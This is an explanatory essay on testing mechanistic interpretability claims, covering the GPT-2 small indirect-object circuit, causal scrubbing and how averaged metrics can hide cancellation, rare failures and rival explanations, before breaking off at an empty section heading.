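# Testing interpretability claims on cases that could refute them

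## What interpretability claims say and how they are usually tested

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal numbers represent, what procedure they carry out, and why a given input leads to a given output. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns, so researchers have to find that out by experiment. An interpretability claim is a conclusion about how a network works, such as that a certain unit detects the colour blue, that a certain set of components finds the repeated word in a sentence, or that a chatbot refused a request because of one word in it. Such a claim can be false and still agree with nearly all the evidence so far. Most tests report an average over many inputs, and whether that average can expose a false claim depends on which inputs are included.

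### The parts of a transformer

Most current work concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

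h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. All the components read from it and write to it.

The term Attn stands for several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. Only heads move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, and its units are called neurons. An activation is any number the network computes for a particular input, whether in a head, a neuron or the stream.

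At the last position the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to sum to one gives the probabilities of the next token. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

logit(a) − logit(b) = ln( p(a) / p(b) )

A difference of zero means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 1 means the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second.

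### Three kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a part of the network represents. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. They require that its activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour associated with the concept. Single neurons are often poor candidates for features because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

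Claims about algorithms describe the steps a network takes from input to output. They usually come with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the claim, carries out the task. Such a claim requires more than correct outputs to be true, because quite different procedures can produce the same answer.

Other claims explain why a model behaves as it does. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Saying that the model used the masculine because the word was "doctor" implies that it might have used a different article for another profession. In their toy version, every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron determines the masculine article. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this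 neuron detects men" then fit the training data equally well, but only the first reading makes the model biased. Uncertainty about what the neuron represents therefore makes the explanation of the model's behaviour uncertain too.

### The tools

An ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, then measures how the output changes. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

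An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether chosen activations carry a particular piece of information. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces those activations with their values from a second input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, and the output changes as it would if the first input had been changed in that respect, this is good evidence that the activations carry information about it.

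A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a model's input or output from its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from one layer whether a chatbot will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, that is stronger evidence, but it shows only that intervening there has an effect under the test conditions. Intervening elsewhere might have the same effect.

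A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of active units. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation vector, z lists the activities of the SAE's units, and D(z) is the reconstruction. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that for any one input most units stay at or near zero. Each unit has a direction in the activations of the original network, an SAE feature, and researchers give it a label, often by reading the texts on which it is most active. Joshi and colleagues grant such a label one thing if it passes the usual check: it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. What the feature causes remains open.

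### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known claim about an algorithm in a language model concerns a small grammatical task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on prompts such as

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary". John is the subject, the one who gives, and his name occurs twice. Mary is the indirect object, the one who receives, and her name has occurred once. Hence the name of the task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues claimed that the model solves it in three steps:

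1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" assigns the steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the token is a repeat, along with the position where it first appeared. Induction Heads produce the same signal less directly, using Previous Token Heads, which write information about each token at the position after it. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the final token, "to". They attend to the second "John", read the signal, and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

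Each link in this chain has some evidence of its own. Wang and colleagues computed what the Name Mover Heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John". Surprisingly, two heads lower the correct answer's score, and knocking out all three Name Mover Heads reduced the model's performance by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over.

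To score the circuit as a whole, they generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, each usable with the two names in either order, and filled in random names, places and objects. Their measure was the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts the full model averaged 3.56, which on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the correct name to the other one on 99.3% of prompts. (Asking whether the model gets the one right next token is apparently a harder test: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small at 79.7% on its own set of IOI prompts.)

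Then they ran the circuit alone, by mean-ablating every attention head outside it and leaving the MLPs in place. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names. Had they averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the fact that some name is a repeat would have survived the ablation, since it holds in all of them. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit. Faithfulness, the closeness of the circuit to the model, was

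|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

or 13% of 3.56, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Note the order of operations. They averaged first and subtracted afterwards.

A stripped-down circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so a good faithfulness score does not establish that a circuit contains everything the model uses. The researchers therefore added a completeness test, which knocks the same heads out of the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. They did agree for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search that picked heads one by one to maximize the disagreement found sets with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The paper reports this failure. The circuit did better on a minimality test, where every component made a difference of at least 1% of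 the original score in some setting. All of these tests compute F over the same kind of prompt.

### Averages and discriminating cases

F is an aggregate measure, one number that summarises many inputs. Accuracy and mean loss are others. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, observe that researchers have mostly judged circuits by how well they match the full model on average, and the habit has lasted. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, who still use the IOI circuit as one of their reference cases, take as their main faithfulness score the average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. For one prompt, with p(t) the model's probability for token t and q(t) the circuit's, the divergence is

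KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Unlike the logit difference, it covers the whole vocabulary rather than just two names, but the final score is again a mean over prompts. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework in which the effect of an intervention and the necessity and sufficiency of a component are all averages over a set of prompts that represents the behaviour.

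An average of this kind measures how well the model or the circuit does on prompts like these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. But when a claim is about a procedure, the average can't distinguish that procedure from a rival that gives the same answers throughout the distribution. A discriminating case, which is an input or an intervention on which two rival claims predict different results, can help tell them apart.

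Wang and colleagues used interventions to distinguish two accounts of the S-Inhibition Heads, which might pass the Name Mover Heads either the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (where the first "John" stood). Both accounts predict the same result on an ordinary run, so they took the heads' output from a sentence with the first two names swapped, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…", and patched it into the run on the original. This should change nothing if the heads pass on the name, because the repeated name is still John, but it should make the model lean towards "John" if they pass on the place, because the patched signal now marks Mary's place as the one to avoid. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, while replacing the names with random ones and keeping their places lowered it only to 2.45. The heads therefore pass on both, but the place has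 the larger effect.

The three steps also have a rival, which is easy to overlook because *Interpretability in the Wild* contains both rules. In its list of steps, the model removes the name that occurs more than once. In its introduction, the rule is to predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The first rule can be called "suppress the repeated name" and the second "suppress the name in the giver's position". In all 15 templates, the repeated name is the giver's or, in a couple of them, the speaker's.

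| Prompt | Suppress the repeated name | Suppress the giver's name |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary went to the store. Mary felt cheerful. John gave a drink to | no name left | Mary |

Using both name orders was sensible because it rules out cruder rivals such as "output the second name", which would be wrong on half of a balanced set. It cannot rule out the giver rule, because the two rules agree on every prompt of the usual form. Adding more of these prompts would make the estimate of the average logit difference more precise, but it would not help decide between the rules.

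A single prompt of the form in the last row, where both names occur twice, is enough to distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-2 small suppresses the giver's name, the extra "Mary" should not matter, and the model should prefer "Mary" about as strongly as before. If it suppresses repeated names, it should suppress both, and most of its preference for "Mary" should disappear. Suppression is a matter of degree, so the prediction concerns the size of the logit difference more than which name has the higher logit.

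## How an average can pass a false claim

An average can refute a claim that rules out the observed value. If the IOI circuit had scored an average logit difference of 0.2 on its own, compared with 3.56 for the full model, researchers could have rejected the claim that the circuit accounts for the model's performance on the task from that number alone. But an average can't refute a false rival claim that predicts the same value, even if researchers add more prompts of the same kind.

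### Causal scrubbing

Some of the clearest examples come from work on causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activations a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks whether performance holds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) so that researchers could derive the experiment mechanically from the hypothesis instead of inventing a new ablation for every claim.

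A hypothesis here has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a smaller graph of the computation it supposedly performs, and a mapping from each node of the smaller graph to a part of the model. In Redwood Research's running example, the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D returns "true" if either check succeeds, and that the third number and component C do not matter.

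Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both have a first number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without harm. The same goes for D, because at least one check succeeds on each input. It does not go for B, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once:

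1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, draw a random input on which the component's supposed value is the same as on the reference.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, draw any input at random.
4. Treat the input drawn for an important component as the reference for whatever feeds into that component, and continue back to the model's inputs.
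5. Compute the output from this patchwork of activations, and its loss against the label of the original reference.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses. The result is the scrubbed loss.

If the hypothesis is true, the scrubbed loss should be about the same as the model's ordinary average loss. Redwood Research report the comparison as a percentage of loss recovered:

100 × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

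L_random is the loss after shuffling the labels, so a score of 0% means the scrubbed model's loss is no better than L_random, and 100% means it matches the original model's loss. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

The test depends only on how the hypothesis groups the inputs. If A actually responds to numbers of 3 or less, the groups are the same as before, so the algorithm makes the same swaps and the score doesn't change. Redwood Research acknowledge that they are testing this weaker claim about groups, and consider it enough for the hypotheses that interest them.

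Even so, the average can refute a hypothesis. Redwood Research tried the method on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, they raise the score of "B". In the usual account, an induction head in the second layer of a two-layer model attends to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token, which it finds using first-layer heads that record each token's predecessor. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss, which was enough to show, without inspecting single examples, that it left out much of what the heads do. When the researchers revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information along several more paths, it recovered 86%.

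A higher percentage does not always mean a truer hypothesis, though. Redwood Research also studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They tested a claim about which heads pass information to the output, along with two more detailed claims about how those heads get their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% or 84% when it included only one of the detailed claims, depending on which one, and 72% when it included both. The fuller hypothesis allowed more swaps, so it had more chances to fail.

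### Testing the test

It is hard to measure how often a test accepts false hypotheses about a trained network, because nobody knows in advance which hypotheses are true. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small computational graphs by hand and running causal scrubbing on true and false hypotheses about them.

They began with a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, and wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added. All 24 give the correct total, but most get the intermediate steps wrong. Scrubbing can detect this. Suppose the model starts by adding the first two digits, but the hypothesis says it starts with the first and third. On the input (5, 6, 7, 2), the first partial sum would then be 12, so the hypothesis allows the component's value to be replaced with its value on (3, 1,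 9, 4), where the first and third digits also add up to 12. But the component holds the sum of the first two digits, so its value changes from 11 to 4, and this swap alone makes the total 7 too low.

The true hypothesis had a scrubbed loss (here the mean squared error) of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels. Exchanging the two digits of the first addition didn't affect the loss, since it doesn't change the partial sum, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the steps wrong. An average was enough to rank the hypotheses correctly here because the model made no errors of its own. No swap could therefore improve its performance, and every harmful swap added to the loss.

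### Cancellation

When a model makes errors, a swap can correct them. Scheurer and colleagues call it "cancellation" when scrubbing improves performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, so that a false hypothesis recovers the full loss.

The simplest example has two-bit inputs, all four equally common. The correct label is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The model returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing may therefore replace an input with any input that has the same second bit, so 00 stays 00 half the time and becomes 10 the other half. The model's output is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the original input was.

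| Input | Label | Model's output | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scheurer and colleagues measured a scrubbed loss of 0.51, with the excess over 0.50 probably due to sampling, and counted this as 100% of the loss recovered. The percentage is strictly undefined, because random labels also give a loss of 0.50 and the formula divides zero by zero. The test still fails to catch the false hypothesis, since the scrubbed loss matches the model's loss even though the hypothesis is wrong about the model's output on half of the inputs. Running the model on the single input 01 would have refuted the hypothesis, because the model returns 0 and the hypothesis predicts 1.

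A model no better than chance is a rather special case, so another example uses a model that performs well above chance. The inputs are lists of numbers. The last number is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The correct answer is the sum, but the model's answer is always 2 too high. According to the hypothesis, the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random.

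For the list 3, 5, +1, the right answer is 9, but the model returns 11. If scrubbing changes the last number to −1, the model returns 9, which happens to be the right answer for the original list. For the list 3, 5, −1, the right answer is 7, and changing the last number to +1 makes the model return 11, an error of 4.

| Last number | Replaced with | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
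| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| either | same number | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2 |

Random labels give an error of 6, so the percentage is well defined this time and equals 100%. The error, averaged over the possible replacements, falls from 2 to 1 on lists ending in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 on lists ending in −1. Grouping the errors by each list's last number would have exposed the mistake.

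The result also depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the model's average loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss would be 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so the hypothesis would fail the test. But squared error only happens to work in this example. In the XOR example, every error is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing.

Scheurer and colleagues found that the problem mostly arises when the model has a high loss, which leaves more room for accidental improvement. With a measure like the logit difference, it can arise even when the model is accurate, because an ablation can push the measure up or down on any prompt. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 higher than the model's on half of the IOI prompts and 2 lower on the rest, Wang and colleagues' faithfulness gap would be zero, because it is the difference between two averages.

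Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor of causal scrubbing, replied in the comments that the method is best seen as computing a prediction of the hypothesis, namely that all the permitted swaps together leave the average output unchanged. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, and he regretted that the original write-up had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He still defended using it to reject hypotheses, since he didn't see how a true one could fail.

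I find this a fair description of the method, and it suggests a remedy.

The hypothesis in the sum example, that the last number is irrelevant, also predicts that always replacing that number with +1 will leave the average error at 2. Instead, the average rises to 3, because the error stays at 2 for lists ending in +1 and rises to 4 for lists ending in −1. So an average can refute the hypothesis under a different intervention.

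### Comparing case by case

Another remedy is to compare the two models on each input before averaging. Causal scrubbing normally looks at the gap between two average losses:

| E[L_model] − E[L_scrubbed] |

One commenter on the post proposed taking the average of the gaps instead:

E | L_model − L_scrubbed |

The original measure is 0 in both cancellation examples. The new measure is 0.5 for XOR and 1 for the sum with an offset.

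Two different outputs can still have the same loss. In the sum example, an answer 2 below the correct one has the same absolute error as an answer 2 above it, even though the answers are 4 apart. Another commenter therefore argued for comparing the two networks' outputs directly, without the labels, for instance by their KL divergence. Scheurer and colleagues welcomed the idea but thought that cancellation could still occur, since they blamed the averaging more than the metric. The commenter has the better argument here, because KL divergence is never negative, so its average over a test set can be zero only if it is zero on every input. A low average can still include a few large values, but that is a separate problem of rare cases, which percentile or maximum scores can help with.

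Errors can also offset each other within a single input, where comparing outputs input by input won't reveal them. Redwood Research describes how this could happen in a model with a heuristic that works only some of the time and other components that reduce its effect. On inputs where the heuristic works, those components only hurt performance, so an explanation that omits them overstates the heuristic's contribution, which can compensate for other omissions. The stripped-down IOI circuit, which left out both the helpful backup heads and the harmful negative heads, may be an example. To find such omissions, researchers have to intervene on the components separately.

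Per-input scores can raise false alarms, too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour on individual prompts. They write Q for the effect of changing the prompt, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", on the model's preference for a singular verb. Their score is

U = | 1 − Q_circuit / Q_model |

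and 0 is the best value. In one set of prompts for GPT-2 small, most had a low U, but one reached 20. That sounds like a total failure of the circuit. But if the full model's effect is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, U is already 20, although the two differ by just 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually went with a Q_model close to zero, while the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where Q_model was larger. They conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. The plain difference is therefore a safer per-input measure than the ratio. KL divergence has drawbacks of its own: Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it, and for networks that output a single number instead of probabilities it is infinite wherever the outputs differ.

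Redwood Research also defend using the average in the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*. They point out that a model's behaviour may be partly noise, and that an explanation of every output would have to explain the noise as well. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would need a detailed explanation. If the question is why a model has a low average loss, they see no reason to demand an explanation of each output. A commenter objected that a component with no net effect on one dataset can be decisive on another. For example, a memorised shortcut might neither help nor hurt on the test set but ruin performance on new inputs.

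Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. An average can test the claim that these components account for the model's average loss on this dataset. But the claim that the model ignores the last number covers every input, so a single input where changing the last number changes the output refutes it.

### Rivals that agree on every test input

Case-by-case comparison cannot distinguish two rival claims that predict the same output in every case. Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the stated domain, whatever their internal steps. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods for sorting a list, are extensionally equivalent on all lists, so an experimenter has to look at the intermediate steps to tell which one a program uses.

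Causal scrubbing checks each node of a hypothesis only up to extensional equivalence, so if one node stands for "sorts the list", a perfect score is no evidence for quicksort over mergesort. A commenter pointed out that if the hypothesis breaks quicksort into several nodes and the model uses mergesort, swapping activations will disrupt the computation and the hypothesis will fail. How much a good score establishes therefore depends on how detailed the hypothesis is.

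Other rival explanations are equivalent only on the test set. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that makes a true-or-false judgement about two numbers, and described it with a simpler formula than the one it computes. The scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. A commenter noticed that the two formulas agree only if both numbers have the same sign. The test inputs were all between 1 and 9, so the test could not reveal the difference. Similarly, the conditions x > y and 1/x < 1/y agree on every pair of positive numbers, so testing a million more such pairs would not separate them, but for x = 2 and y = −3 the first is true and the second is false.

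The same problem affects the neuron in Lee and colleagues' toy translation model that might detect either doctors or men. Redwood Research lists this among the limits of its method, because two features that always occur together in the dataset group the inputs identically and get the same score. An input with only one of the features, such as a female doctor, would tell them apart. When two explanations predict the same output for every possible input, as with the sorting methods, only an intervention on the internal steps can distinguish them. Identifiability is the question of whether any available observation would single out one explanation.

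### Rare cases

The inputs that would refute a claim are often already in the dataset, but there are too few of them to affect the average much. If a claim is right on most inputs and wrong by an amount d on a fraction ε of them, the average moves by only εd. Suppose a circuit's logit difference matched GPT-2 small's exactly on 99% of IOI prompts and was 5 too low on the other 1%, which is enough to turn a typical preference for the right name into a preference for the wrong one. The average would fall by 0.05, about a ninth of the gap that Wang and colleagues reported between their circuit and the full model. A set of 100,000 prompts would contain a thousand such failures, and doubling the set would double their number without changing the average.

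If researchers suspect which inputs are affected, they can score those separately, but this is harder when they don't know how to divide the data. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) faced this problem in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They argue that models make many sudden advances on particular subsets of the data, and that these disappear in the average loss because they happen at different times. Loss curves, which plot this average as training proceeds, are mostly smooth and so suggest gradual learning.

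The subsets came from tracking the loss on each example and grouping the examples whose losses fell together. For a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, this recovered groups that matched the positions of the digits in the answer, but it did not recover the skill of carrying a digit. When an example requires several skills, its loss curve mixes them, just as the overall curve mixes examples.

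They therefore split each example's loss further, by direction of movement in the space of the model's weights. If θ_t is the list of weights at checkpoint t and b is a direction of length 1, the change in the loss on example x that is due to movement along b is approximately

(b · ∇L(x; θ_t)) × (b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t))

The first factor is how steeply the loss on x changes in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved in it. The full method also corrects for curvature. Grouping the examples by these finer curves separated them by carrying as well as by digit position. So even the loss on a single example can be an aggregate that hides what the model has learned.

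### Patterns that no individual shows

In all of these cases the average leaves something out, but an average can also have a feature that no individual has. Psychologists have known this since the 1950s, when Estes and others pointed out that a group's average learning curve need not have the same form as the curve of anyone in the group.

The best-known example is how people get faster with practice. Response times averaged over people seemed to follow a power law, in which learning slows relative to what remains to be learned. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that exponential curves, in which the relative pace stays constant, describe individuals better. In *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, Murre and Chessa (2011) explain that both findings could be correct, because averaging exponential curves tends to produce something close to a power function.

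A short calculation shows why. Let the part of a skill that person k has yet to learn after time t be e^(−kt), where k is that person's rate of learning. Suppose that rates vary across people with density e^(−k), so that slow learners are common and very fast ones are rare. The group average is then

∫ e^(−k) e^(−kt) dk = 1 / (1 + t)

with k running from 0 to infinity. This is exactly a power function. The fast learners finish early, and from then on the average mostly reflects the slow ones, so the group appears to slow down although nobody in it does. A researcher who inferred from the average that the learning process itself loses pace would be wrong about every participant, and testing more participants would only make the power curve smoother. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) calls the early support for the power law an artefact of averaging. In most of the experimental paradigms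 it covers, the evidence favoured an exponential with an initial delay.

Averages over training runs can mislead in the same way as averages over people. Runs of the same training procedure usually differ in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalised to the longer numbers and one that largely failed. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, mainly because the share of successful runs grew. If half of the runs score 90% and half score 5%, the average of 47.5% seems to support the claim that models of this size have half learned to generalise, although the claim is false of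 every run.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting part of its final layers with 80 different seeds and retraining it on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. One cluster stayed near 0% accuracy because those models never learned the answer format, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so the split was not an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

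An average over seeds can represent the individual runs well. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty language-model training runs, reports mostly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with two outliers among the 410-million-parameter models. Plotting the runs separately shows whether the average is misleading.

Averaging can also produce a false claim about a circuit. Researchers often find a circuit by scoring the importance of each connection on many prompts, averaging the scores and keeping the connections that score highest. Wu and colleagues instead looked for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts testing whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. A circuit built from scores averaged over both groups could therefore combine parts of two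 mechanisms and fail to describe what the model does on either kind of sentence. Circuits within a single template were mostly very similar, so averaging over one template is much less likely to mislead.

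## Stating a claim so that a result could refute it

A test can count against a claim only if the claim rules out some of the test's possible results. Many interpretability claims rule out very little. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed this on researchers' reliance on intuition, citing two popular kinds of work as examples: heatmaps that explain a single decision and descriptions of single neurons.

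### Heatmaps and single neurons

A saliency method marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's decision, usually by calculating how sensitive the output is to each part. For a photograph that the network classified as a cat, the result might be a heatmap that is brightest over the ears. People also find ears and outlines striking, so the map could look right for reasons unrelated to the network, and it doesn't show that the network recognises cats by their ears. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by resetting all of a model's parameters to random values, or by training it on shuffled labels. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as before. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

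Researchers who study single neurons often describe each one by the input that excites it most. Leavitt and Morcos borrow Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A search for its best input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Measuring how a neuron responds to whole categories of input avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. One well-known neuron tracks the sentiment of a text, yet ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

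Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with that neuron present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between classes. The networks largely didn't need class selectivity, and some performed better with the penalty.

To show how a claim can be improved, Leavitt and Morcos take one about neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves, and grade four versions of it:

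- **Very weak:** such neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** if feature selectivity is important, the network should contain such neurons. This could be false, but a few selective neurons might turn up by chance, or exist without doing anything.
- **Average:** if feature selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy. This is a causal prediction with a definite experiment.
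- **Strong:** ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions that combine many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The strong version's main advantage over the average one is that it includes a rival hypothesis and a result that would favour that rival. Leavitt and Morcos also credit the strong version with separating necessity from sufficiency. That seems wrong, because both experiments are ablations, and Leavitt and Morcos point out earlier in the paper that single-neuron ablation can't test sufficiency.

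### Five steps

A researcher can turn a vague claim into a testable one in five steps:

1. Name the component and the inputs that the claim covers.
2. Decide whether the claim is only about what the model computes, or also about the steps.
3. List the rivals.
4. Write down which results would refute the claim.
5. Fix the measure and the threshold before looking at the results.

A claim needs to say which inputs it covers, because a component may behave differently on other inputs. Lee and colleagues mention an SAE feature for refusal that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. This result refutes a claim about all text, but not a claim about chats. If the researchers never stated the scope, they can narrow the claim to chats after seeing the result.

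For the second step, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use the recall of facts as their example. Given France and "capital", the model returns Paris. It might do this by raising the scores of everything associated with France, with capitals, and with the two together, then adding the scores and picking the highest. Or it could look up "capital of France" as a single entry. Both methods give Paris, so correct answers can't refute either explanation. But if the model adds up separate scores, hiding the word "capital" from it should still leave the scores of French things raised. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies find a component that affects the behaviour but don't specify what operation it performs.

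They also say that a prediction should at least differ from what one would expect of an untrained model, and that researchers should ask whether any other plausible mechanism predicts the same result.

Stating only the expected result may not distinguish a hypothesis from its rivals, because a rival may predict the same result. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), language-model agents test hypotheses about the parts of a circuit. Before each experiment, an agent has to fill in a form with the prediction, the procedure, the inputs and the expected result. This is stricter than much human practice, but the form has no field for rival hypotheses or for results that would count against the hypothesis.

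The last step, setting a numerical threshold, means that the claim either passes or fails and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one afterwards. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives "this head is an induction head" as an example of a claim that is meaningful but not verifiable as it stands, because a sceptic can't tell a real discovery from an explanation fitted to noise. The revised hypothesis about induction heads recovered 86% of the loss under causal scrubbing. Whether that is a pass depends on the threshold, and passing a threshold chosen after seeing the 86% would be little evidence for the hypothesis.

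Researchers have to decide in advance how they will measure a result, as well as what number would refute the claim. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They then compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, and much less when they broke the ties at random. Suppose the same 20 heads tie for the ten places in both models. A fixed rule based on position in the network picks the same ten heads in both, an overlap of 100%, while random choices have five heads in common on average. Whether two models "share a circuit" could therefore depend on a tie-breaking rule that a paper might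 not report.

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) judges each prediction by comparing its confidence interval with a threshold for the smallest effect that matters. If that threshold were 0.5, an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 would support the prediction and one from 0.1 to 0.3 would count against it. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 would be inconclusive, and a researcher who had accepted this rule in advance couldn't report it as a success.

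### "This head tracks the subject"

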